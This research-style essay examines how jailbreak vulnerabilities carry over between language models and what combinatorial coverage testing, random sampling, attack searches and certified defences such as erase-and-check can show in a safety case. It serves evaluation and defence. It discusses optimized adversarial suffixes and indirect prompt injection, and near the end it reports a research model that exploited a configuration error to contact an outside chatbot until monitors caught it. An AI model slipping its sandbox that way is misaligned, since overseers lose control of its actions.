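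The experiment covered 25 pretraining recipes, which are collections of text chosen and filtered in different ways. For each recipe, the team took three existing models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They then ran the same safety training twice on each of the 75 models, changing only the order of the examples between runs.

Every model received 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in readable jailbreaks and produced 20 responses to each. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that an automated judge did not label as refusals. A prompt is reliably vulnerable if that share is at least 90%, usually at least 18 of the 20 responses.

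The team also compared twelve models trained with the same recipe, made from three pretraining runs with four rounds of safety training each. Only 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7 percent) were reliably vulnerable in all twelve. Another 215 (6.7 percent) had a vulnerability of at most one in ten in every model.

The 4.7 percent exaggerates the disagreement, because a prompt has to pass the same test on all twelve models. If a prompt had a 95 percent chance of getting past each model's refusal on any given try, it would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least 18 times out of 20 on one model, but only a 39 percent chance of doing so on all twelve.

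Comparing two models at a time avoids most of this problem. The carry-over rate is the share of one model's reliably vulnerable prompts that are also reliably vulnerable in the other. The flip share is the share of all prompts that are reliably vulnerable in exactly one of the two. The table gives averages for the 150 models.

| What the two models share | Carry-over rate (%) | Flip share (%) | Correlation of vulnerability |
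|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining run and recipe | 75.0 | 10.8 | 0.984 |
| recipe only | 60.9 | 17.0 | 0.811 |
| neither | 58.7 | 17.9 | 0.779 |

These figures imply that about 22 percent of prompts are reliably vulnerable in a typical model, so the carry-over rate between unrelated models would be about the same. Even models trained on different text therefore share many weaknesses. But a new pretraining run on the same text lowers the carry-over rate by 14 points, and changing the text as well lowers it by only two more.

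### Sampling noise and shared ancestry

Some flips happen by chance. If a prompt gets past two identical models 90 percent of the time, it has a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least 18 times in 20 tries on each, so the two models will land on different sides of that threshold 44 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the 10.8 percent flip share for models with a common pretraining run as an upper bound on their real differences. Sampling noise should affect the other pairs about as much, so most of the additional six or seven percentage points in their flip share probably reflect real differences.

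The correlations in the table already include a correction for noise. The team compared each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones to estimate its reliability $\rho$, which is the correlation to expect between two separate sets of 20 responses from that model. They then divided the measured correlation $r$ between models a and b by the highest value that noise would allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

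For one typical pair that shared a run, this raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985. For a typical pair from separate runs on the same recipe, it rose only from 0.771 to 0.813, so noise can't explain most of the gap.

Complete reversals, in which one model was at least 90 percent vulnerable to a prompt and the other at most 10 percent, were rare. Models from separate runs of the same recipe showed reversals on about seven prompts per pair. Among pairs that shared a run, there was one reversal in 240,825 comparisons.

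The judge's labels are weaker evidence because the judge often missed refusals. Correcting for this lowers average vulnerability from 53 to 28 percent, so some of the "reliably vulnerable" prompts may not be vulnerable. However, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, without seeing the judge's labels, and in their labels, models that shared a run still agreed more closely than models that didn't.

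Which prompts a model fails on depends on the individual pretraining run, even when the seed is the same. The team repeated one run twice with the same starting weights and the same order of text. Small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations made the results diverge, and models from the three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844. A developer who repeats a recipe exactly can therefore expect a somewhat different list of failing prompts.

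### Templates, requests and their pairings

The prompt set includes 1,212 prompts with two named factors, a harmful request (one of 300) and the jailbreak template it is put into (one of 91). For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, added the two effects, and subtracted the sum from the measured vulnerability. The remainder is the effect of pairing that template with that request, which is an interaction of effect order 2.

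These remainders had a correlation of 0.946 between models that shared a pretraining run, so they aren't just noise. Between models trained in separate runs on the same recipe, the correlation was only 0.421. The average effects of the templates carried over better, with a rank correlation of 0.741. Two testers studying models from separate runs could therefore both correctly report that template and request interact, but disagree about which pairings are dangerous.

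A ceiling effect may explain some of the remainder, but it is unlikely to make separate runs disagree because it would distort all models' results in similar ways.

Even the most effective template often differed between models. It was the same for 67 percent of model pairs that shared a run, but for only 27 percent of pairs from separate runs of the same recipe, which is still far above chance with 91 templates. Large differences between templates were more consistent. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a separate run 25 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for leads above 20 points.

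Part of the difference between runs comes from how strongly each prompt activates a model's refusal direction. For 12 pairs of models from separate runs, the team edited one model's activations while it answered. On each prompt, they set the activation along that model's own refusal direction to match the other model's, after putting both on a common scale. This raised the pair's correlation about halfway to the level for models from the same run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, agreement fell.

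The two models' refusal directions were nearly perpendicular because each training run develops its own internal coordinates. Internal factors may describe failures in the same terms across models, but a tester can't reuse one model's measurements, such as its refusal direction, on another.

### Word interactions that models share

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues reported more agreement between models that differ much more in their training. They compared open models ranging from the early BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each prompt, they chose ten meaningful words, ran all 1,024 masked versions, and broke down the score for one next token into AND and OR interactions, as Qin, Wang and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. They counted an interaction as shared if it was strong in both models and had the same sign.

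Models shared between 2 and 22 interactions on average, with 58 to 78 not shared. The shared ones tended to be stronger and involve fewer words. They also mostly raised the score, while the others largely canceled out. To measure how much the shared interactions contributed, Lou and colleagues calculated

$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non-shared}}|}$$

where each $v$ is the sum of the effects in one group. Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 61 to 77 percent, including for pairs from different developers.

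That range overstates how similar the models are. Suppose the shared interactions add up to +3, while the others contribute +5 and −4. The unshared effects mostly cancel, so κ is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, even though their total magnitude is three times that of the shared effects. Lou and colleagues also picked a token to which both models assigned a high probability, which favors agreement.

The two ranges imply about 80 interactions per model, out of 2,046 possible. If each model's 80 were random, with random signs, two models would share fewer than two on average. An overlap of 2 is therefore close to chance, while 22 is well above it. Chance could also make shared interactions look simpler, because ten words form only 45 pairs but 252 groups of five, so a coincidental match is more likely on a pair. The study used only 20 samples from each of two collections, financial texts and Wikipedia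 articles, and included no refusals.

Larger studies also find that models make similar ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for how tempting the wrong answers to each question were and still found more agreement than expected among 38 models. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most in structure.

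### Agreement in general and disagreement at the edge

The two main results conflict less than their titles suggest. A correlation of 0.78 between models trained on different text is high, and a κ of 70 percent still allows large differences. In both studies, simpler effects also carried over between models better than complex ones.

Models could also share most of what determines their answers and still differ on prompts they only narrowly refuse or answer. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero, and the score is the sum of a part common to all models and a part specific to each, which is either +1 or −1. For a plainly harmful request, the common part might be 5, so every model refuses. Jailbreaks are designed to push the score toward zero. If one lowers the common part to 0.5, one model scores 1.5 and refuses while another scores −0.5 and complies. The specific part is the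 same size in both cases, but it changes the outcome only for the jailbreak.

Chang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs was larger for jailbreak prompts (0.173) than for plain harmful requests (0.100). This support is indirect because no one has measured word interactions on jailbreaks in models that differ only in their pretraining run. Chang and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could mask words in prompts that break models from one run but not another and see whether the interactions differ or only the final balance does.

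Model size is another possible explanation. Lou and colleagues found more sharing among advanced models, while Chang and colleagues only tested models with up to a billion parameters. The gap between Chang and colleagues' runs was similar at 150 million, 300 million and a billion parameters, but this range is too narrow to predict whether the gap persists in the largest current models.

### From one version to the next

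Developers often make a new version by keeping the pretrained model and changing the post-training. Chang and colleagues tested a similar case by replacing the safety examples used in the first stage of post-training. Models from the same pretraining run, one with the old examples and one with the new, had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety training.

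The change was concentrated in the prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection whose training examples were among those the team had removed. The correlation was 0.390 for these 2,000 prompts and 0.821 for the 1,212 built from templates. Testers should therefore be most reluctant to reuse old results for the kinds of prompt that the new training data affects most directly.

An update that improves a model on average can also make individual results worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed between 17 and 40 problems that the old one had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's probabilities, predicted such losses across all tasks and updates. The study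 did not cover refusals, but its results give no reason to assume that a new version will still refuse a prompt that the old one refused.

A new model's overall failure rate is easier to estimate than the list of prompts it will fail on. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used results from 192 models to estimate how difficult each prompt in eight safety benchmarks was. About ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a new model's score on several of the benchmarks. But a score on one benchmark doesn't always predict a score on another. A single scale explained only 47 percent of the variance in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while three scales explained 77 percent.

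The attack success rate also depends on the whole system, including its standing instructions. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares 100 versions of one small model that differ only in those instructions. Their attack success rates ranged from 22 to 80 percent.

A ranking of risky combinations can help testers decide what to test first. In M3-Test, a test order learned from other models found more affected questions than any of the alternatives. Transfer can also depend on which model an attack first worked on. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for attacks that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model that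 fails on most tasks will fail on most of any list. Still, testers can expect attacks that work on a strong model to transfer more often than those that work on a weak one.

Order estimates have the least evidence of carrying over between models. None of these studies estimated a trigger order on one model and checked it on another. An, Song and colleagues measured effect order using the same five factors in each model, and found pair terms close to zero in three Qwen3 models but clear ones in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The template experiment suggests that even two models with the same order can have different dangerous pairs. A tester can use an estimate from one model to choose the initial strength of coverage for another, but has to run the combinations again and keep checking whether larger combinations fail.

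## What a coverage result can support in a safety argument

A developer who has rerun the combinations on a new model still has to decide what the result shows. Many industries put such conclusions in a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize one published AI safety case because it supports a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone and omits the argument that should connect that evidence to the claim.

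"The tests covered all pairs and the model passed" has the same gap. To conclude that the model will not fail in use, the developer needs four premises:

1. The factors include everything about the input that matters.
2. No failure needs more than t factor settings.
3. One prompt represents its cell, so if it passes, the rest of the cell would pass too.
4. Use stays within the tested levels.

If all four hold and a test set with t-way coverage passes, no input can fail in use, because the tests have already included every group of settings that could cause a failure.

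The interaction rule from ordinary software supports only the premise about t. The developer has to justify the other premises from knowledge of the model and its users.

The premise that one prompt represents its cell is old in software testing. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, calls it the uniformity hypothesis and says testers should keep dividing the inputs into smaller classes until any two members of a class are equally good at revealing a given error. For AI systems, he asks only that members of a class fail at about the same rate, and he concedes that testers can hardly achieve even this systematically.

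An optimized suffix breaks at least one of the four premises, but which one depends on how the tester describes it.

| How the tester describes the suffix | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| another wording of a neutral, direct request in English | one prompt represents its cell |
| a property missing from the list of factors | the factors include everything that matters |
| a new level of a factor called "ending", tested only with ordinary endings | use stays within the tested levels |
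| 20 tokens in 20 positions, where each position is a factor | no failure needs more than t settings |

Changing the factors can therefore make one premise true and another false. For example, adding the factor "ends in gibberish" fills the gap in the list of factors, but its "yes" level contains an enormous number of strings. Nearly all of them are harmless, so a test with one of them would probably pass.

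### How many prompts each combination needs

Suppose the chatbot is vulnerable to urgent requests in Welsh, but only 1 percent of such prompts make it fail. A single test of that combination misses the fault 99 percent of the time. If a share q of the prompts fail, the chance that n independent prompts include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For this to reach 95 percent, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

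| Share of prompts that fail | Chance that one test finds the fault | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | about 3 million |

If every prompt in a cell has a 1 percent chance of failing, the cell fully satisfies Wiesbrock's version of the uniformity hypothesis, but a single test would still miss the fault 99 times in 100. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may be inadequate when a model's outputs are random.

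With 299 prompts for each of its four tests, the chatbot's pairwise array grows to 1,196 prompts. For the device with 20 inputs of ten values each, the 180 pairwise tests become 53,820, and the 20,000 four-way tests become about six million. These totals are still tiny compared with the 10²⁰ full combinations, so the covering array remains useful. But it reduces only the number of combinations to test, not the number of prompts each combination needs.

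The calculation also requires independent prompts. Suppose the tester produces 299 prompts by filling in ten templates with different names and dates, and the template alone determines whether the chatbot fails. The tester then effectively has ten prompts. If 1 percent of all possible templates cause a failure, the chance of having picked at least one of them is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent.

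### Covering the tokens themselves

If every token position is a factor, no prompt has to stand in for another, but the number of tests becomes prohibitive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, pairwise coverage of any two positions needs at least 50,000², or 2.5 billion, tests. At a thousand tests per second, that would take 29 days. Three-way coverage needs at least 125 trillion tests, which would take about 4,000 years at the same rate.

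Even then, the tester could rule out only failures that need three tokens or fewer. In the experiments that replaced or masked tokens in optimized strings, most tokens mattered. Covering every combination of tokens at 20 positions would take about 10⁹⁴ tests.

A tester could sort the vocabulary into 20 classes, such as punctuation, numbers and word fragments, with 2,500 tokens in each. Pairwise coverage of two positions would then need only 400 tests, one for each pair of classes. But if a failure requires one particular token in each position, a test with the right two classes has only a one in 6.25 million (2,500²) chance of containing both tokens. Finding the failure with certainty would take 6.25 million tests for each of the 400 pairs, or 2.5 billion in total, the same number as without classes. Grouping tokens saves tests only if the tokens in a class have similar effects on the model.

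### The case for measuring inputs

NIST and Virginia Tech run a joint project on testing software that contains AI. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* says the project aims to give practitioners a foundation in combinatorial testing, including tools that measure how well a dataset covers the combinations a system may meet. Staff from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attended the project's first workshop in September 2024.

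Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run. For life-critical aviation software, they must also show that every condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, explains that such measures don't suit a neural network, because its behavior comes from connections formed by training rather than from written decisions. NIST also doubts that neuron coverage has much to do with safety. Developers of self-driving cars have often counted miles instead, which measures how long they tested but not what conditions the car met.

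Input coverage fills part of this gap. Without access to the model, a tester can calculate the share of t-way combinations that a test set contains and list the missing ones. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash involving four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Ordinary driving might never produce that combination, but a coverage measurement would show that it was missing if all four had been included as factors.

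A 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on automated driving, cited by NIST, also provides some experimental support. Tests with 3-way coverage found every type of fault in the study, while random and search-based tests missed some types in some experiments. In driving simulations like these, the tester can set the factors directly, which is harder to do with the meaning of a sentence.

Cody and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage predicts errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and then showed it rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether that digit has a closed loop, how dark the image was, and where it fell on a map produced by a second network that compresses images. An image counted as "covered" if every pair of its factor levels had appeared together in at least one training image.

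| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images (%) | Accuracy on uncovered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 31 | 10 |

Images with new pairs of levels were clearly harder for the network, but the covered column shows that coverage is not a guarantee. The network got 99 percent of new upright images right. When the images were rotated 45 degrees, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 contained no new pair, yet the network got about half of those wrong, which a tester with only these factors would have had no reason to expect.

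Cody and colleagues also compared whole sets of images. As the rotation increased and accuracy fell, a larger share of the upright set's pairs was missing from the rotated set. The share of the rotated set's pairs that were new to the network is a more obvious warning sign, but it stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. In early experiments that left out the map factor, coverage did not correlate with error, because darkness and closed loops hardly change when a digit is rotated.

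The Virginia Tech group therefore had reason to be cautious about the choice of factors. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) recommends combinatorial testing for large input spaces but adds that its effectiveness "relies on the modeling of the input parameters and their corresponding values". *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024), by members of both institutions, makes the modest claim that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence".

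Coverage measures which combinations of factors testers have tried, and a list of missing combinations is useful even if the list of factors is imperfect. A high coverage score adds more confidence if earlier tests with the same factors found the failures that mattered. In M3-Test, Wan and Wang judge each smaller test set by the failures it exposes, not by input coverage alone.

### Accidents and attacks

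A defender of coverage can reply that the gibberish suffix is an unfair objection, because a user who wants help with a prescription will not type 20 particular tokens by chance. The suffix shows that an attacker can break the chatbot, not that it fails in ordinary use, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Established practice supports this separation. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases apart from security cases, which deal with deliberate attacks. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues also treat adversarial testing as a separate technique with its own tools.

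Cody and colleagues respond similarly to a 2019 criticism by Li and colleagues, who argued that dividing inputs into levels creates a space with few natural inputs and a great many adversarial ones, so covering that space provides little evidence about natural inputs. Cody and colleagues therefore compare only sets of natural images with each other. This is a good answer for accidental failures, but it leaves adversarial inputs untested.

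If a safety argument makes separate claims about accidental failures and attacks, a coverage result can still support the first claim despite the adversarial suffix. But coverage can miss accidental failures too. In M3-Test, nobody was attacking the models, yet many questions that passed a smaller test set failed elsewhere in the grid. The boundary between accidents and attacks is also less clear for language models than for most machines. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request is ordinary, but a web page or other text that the model reads contains an attack. Anyone making a claim about accidental failures therefore has to specify whose text the model reads, as well as who is using it.

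### Two statements about the same tests

Suppose the developer runs the chatbot's four-test array with 299 randomly drawn wordings per test, and the chatbot refuses all 1,196 requests. An overclaiming statement might read:

> Testing covered all two-factor interactions and found no failures. Because nearly all failures involve only a few factors, the chatbot is safe against requests for help forging prescriptions.

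A defensible statement is longer:

> Version 3.1 of the chatbot, with its standard instructions, refused all 1,196 test requests for help with forging a prescription. The requests varied in language (English or Welsh), tone (neutral or urgent) and framing (direct question or short story). They used four of the eight possible combinations, which together included every pairing of settings from two different factors, such as Welsh with urgent. For each combination tested, the test team drew 299 wordings at random from its prompt generator and ran each once. If 1 percent of the generator's wordings for one of these combinations caused failures, the team had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The team did not test the other four combinations (neutral English stories, urgent direct questions in English, neutral direct questions in Welsh, and urgent Welsh stories), other languages,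 or strings designed to break the model.

The percentage in the first statement is accurate, but the conclusion depends on all four premises, none of which is stated. It also depends on a rule about ordinary software, with no evidence that the rule holds for this chatbot and these factors.

The second statement names the version and its instructions because a change to either can change which prompts fail. It mentions the generator because the 1 percent figure applies only to wordings that the generator could have produced. If real users write in slang and the generator never does, the tests give no failure rate for slang. The statement also lists the untested combinations, such as an urgent Welsh request framed as a short story.

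The developer could add a claim about interaction order, such as "no pair of these settings was enough to make the chatbot fail reliably", which the results support well. If a pair of settings made even half of the wordings fail, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be negligible. The developer would need much more evidence to claim an upper limit on the trigger order of all failures, because the tests found no failures whose order could be measured.

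### Random samples from expected use

A covering array deliberately includes rare combinations about as often as common ones, so it is a poor source of overall failure rates. Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a system that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 percent.

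Either tester could get the right answer by reweighting the results according to how common each kind of input is, but a list of factors and levels doesn't include that information. Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every class of input and drawing tests accordingly. For a chatbot already in use, the developer can sample real requests instead, if privacy rules allow it.

If n random requests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate p comes from setting the chance of that result to 5 percent:

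$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean samples, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. If one of the samples fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent. A service with a million requests a day and a true failure rate just under 0.1 percent would fail almost a thousand times daily. A developer who needs a limit of one in a million has to collect about three million clean samples.

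A random sample can miss failures on rare combinations of factors, while a small covering array can miss occasional failures on common ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is both Welsh and urgent, and the chatbot fails on every such request. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 3 percent chance of including one, whereas test 4 of the array is certain to find the fault. Suppose instead that the chatbot fails on 1 percent of ordinary English requests. The random sample will almost certainly reveal the problem, but the chatbot will probably pass a four-test array with one prompt per test.

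The tasks in the sample also have to be about as long as those in real use. In a July 2026 post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI writes that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix and length of tasks in real deployment. After incidents led the company to pause internal use of a new model, it built adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model on those tests made its behavior safer in use. A tester who covers every pair of settings for single prompts learns little about a task of several hundred steps, where the harm may come from the whole sequence.

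### Searches and certificates

To assess the risk from deliberate attacks, the developer needs to try attacking the model. One success disproves the claim that no string of a given kind works, and some automated attacks still succeed against leading models. A search that finds no working string supports a narrower claim, which should specify the search method, the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts.

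The 3/n rule can still help if each complete search counts as one trial. Suppose a developer draws 300 harmful requests at random and runs the same search on each, with 10,000 attempts per request, and every search fails. With 95 percent confidence, that search would succeed on at most about 1 percent of similar requests. This limit applies only to that search with 10,000 attempts per request.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof about every change in a stated set. One method, erase-and-check, runs a filter that labels text as harmful or harmless on the full prompt and on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to the last 20. If the filter labels any of these harmful, the system refuses.

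Suppose the filter correctly labels a plain request for a forged prescription as harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of at most 20 tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request, so the system refuses. Running the filter 21 times therefore guarantees refusal for about 10⁹⁴ suffixes, including those that nobody has found. The proof assumes nothing about interaction order.

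But the guarantee covers only a narrow set of changes. It doesn't cover a 21-token suffix, a rewritten request, or gibberish in the middle of a sentence. Protecting against even three added tokens anywhere in a 40-token prompt would take 10,701 checks. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognizing the plain request as harmful. The filter can also flag harmless prompts, such as "How do people forge prescriptions, and how can a pharmacist spot them?", which begins with words that might look harmful on their own. A developer who reports a certificate should therefore state the permitted changes and the rate of false alarms.

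### Untested inputs in the safety cases of 2026

In its recent safety documents, OpenAI doesn't rely on having tested every important input. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behavior. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in. For models still in research, OpenAI writes that it can't yet rely on training alone to prevent harm. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

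Before releasing a leading model, OpenAI uses an automated attacker to recheck the model's resistance. After release, AI agents and people look for misuse across accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that outside parties test the most capable models, and that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

An incident on September 20, 2026 shows why the extra layers matter. During training, a research model exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. The monitors could detect that the model had reached the internet whether or not anyone had listed the configuration error as a factor beforehand.

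Layers help less if the same input can defeat several of them. If a harmful request gets past the model 10 percent of the time and past a separate filter 10 percent of the time, and the two fail independently, it gets past both 1 percent of the time. An attacker who can test strings against the whole system will look for the ones that defeat both, so multiplying the two rates would understate the risk.

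OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

NIST's guidance gives coverage a larger role. On its page about autonomous systems, NIST suggests that testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations "can provide high assurance", because all or nearly all failures in past research involved at most six factors. NIST also describes assurance for systems with neural networks as an unsolved problem on the same page. The second statement is easier to defend for language models, because the six-factor figure comes mainly from conventional software and raising t fixes only one of the four premises.

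Feakins and colleagues object more generally to calling a system safe because its developer tested it and found no problems. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout design and operation, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. Their approach requires developers to record the risks that remain after each safeguard and name someone to decide whether to accept those risks or spend more on reducing them.

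The findings of a coverage report can go directly into such a record. In the chatbot example, each of the four untested combinations can have an entry, and the person responsible can order more tests or accept the gap. Nobody can list undiscovered suffixes individually, so whoever keeps the record can only state that such strings probably exist and name the safeguards that should limit the damage when someone finds one.
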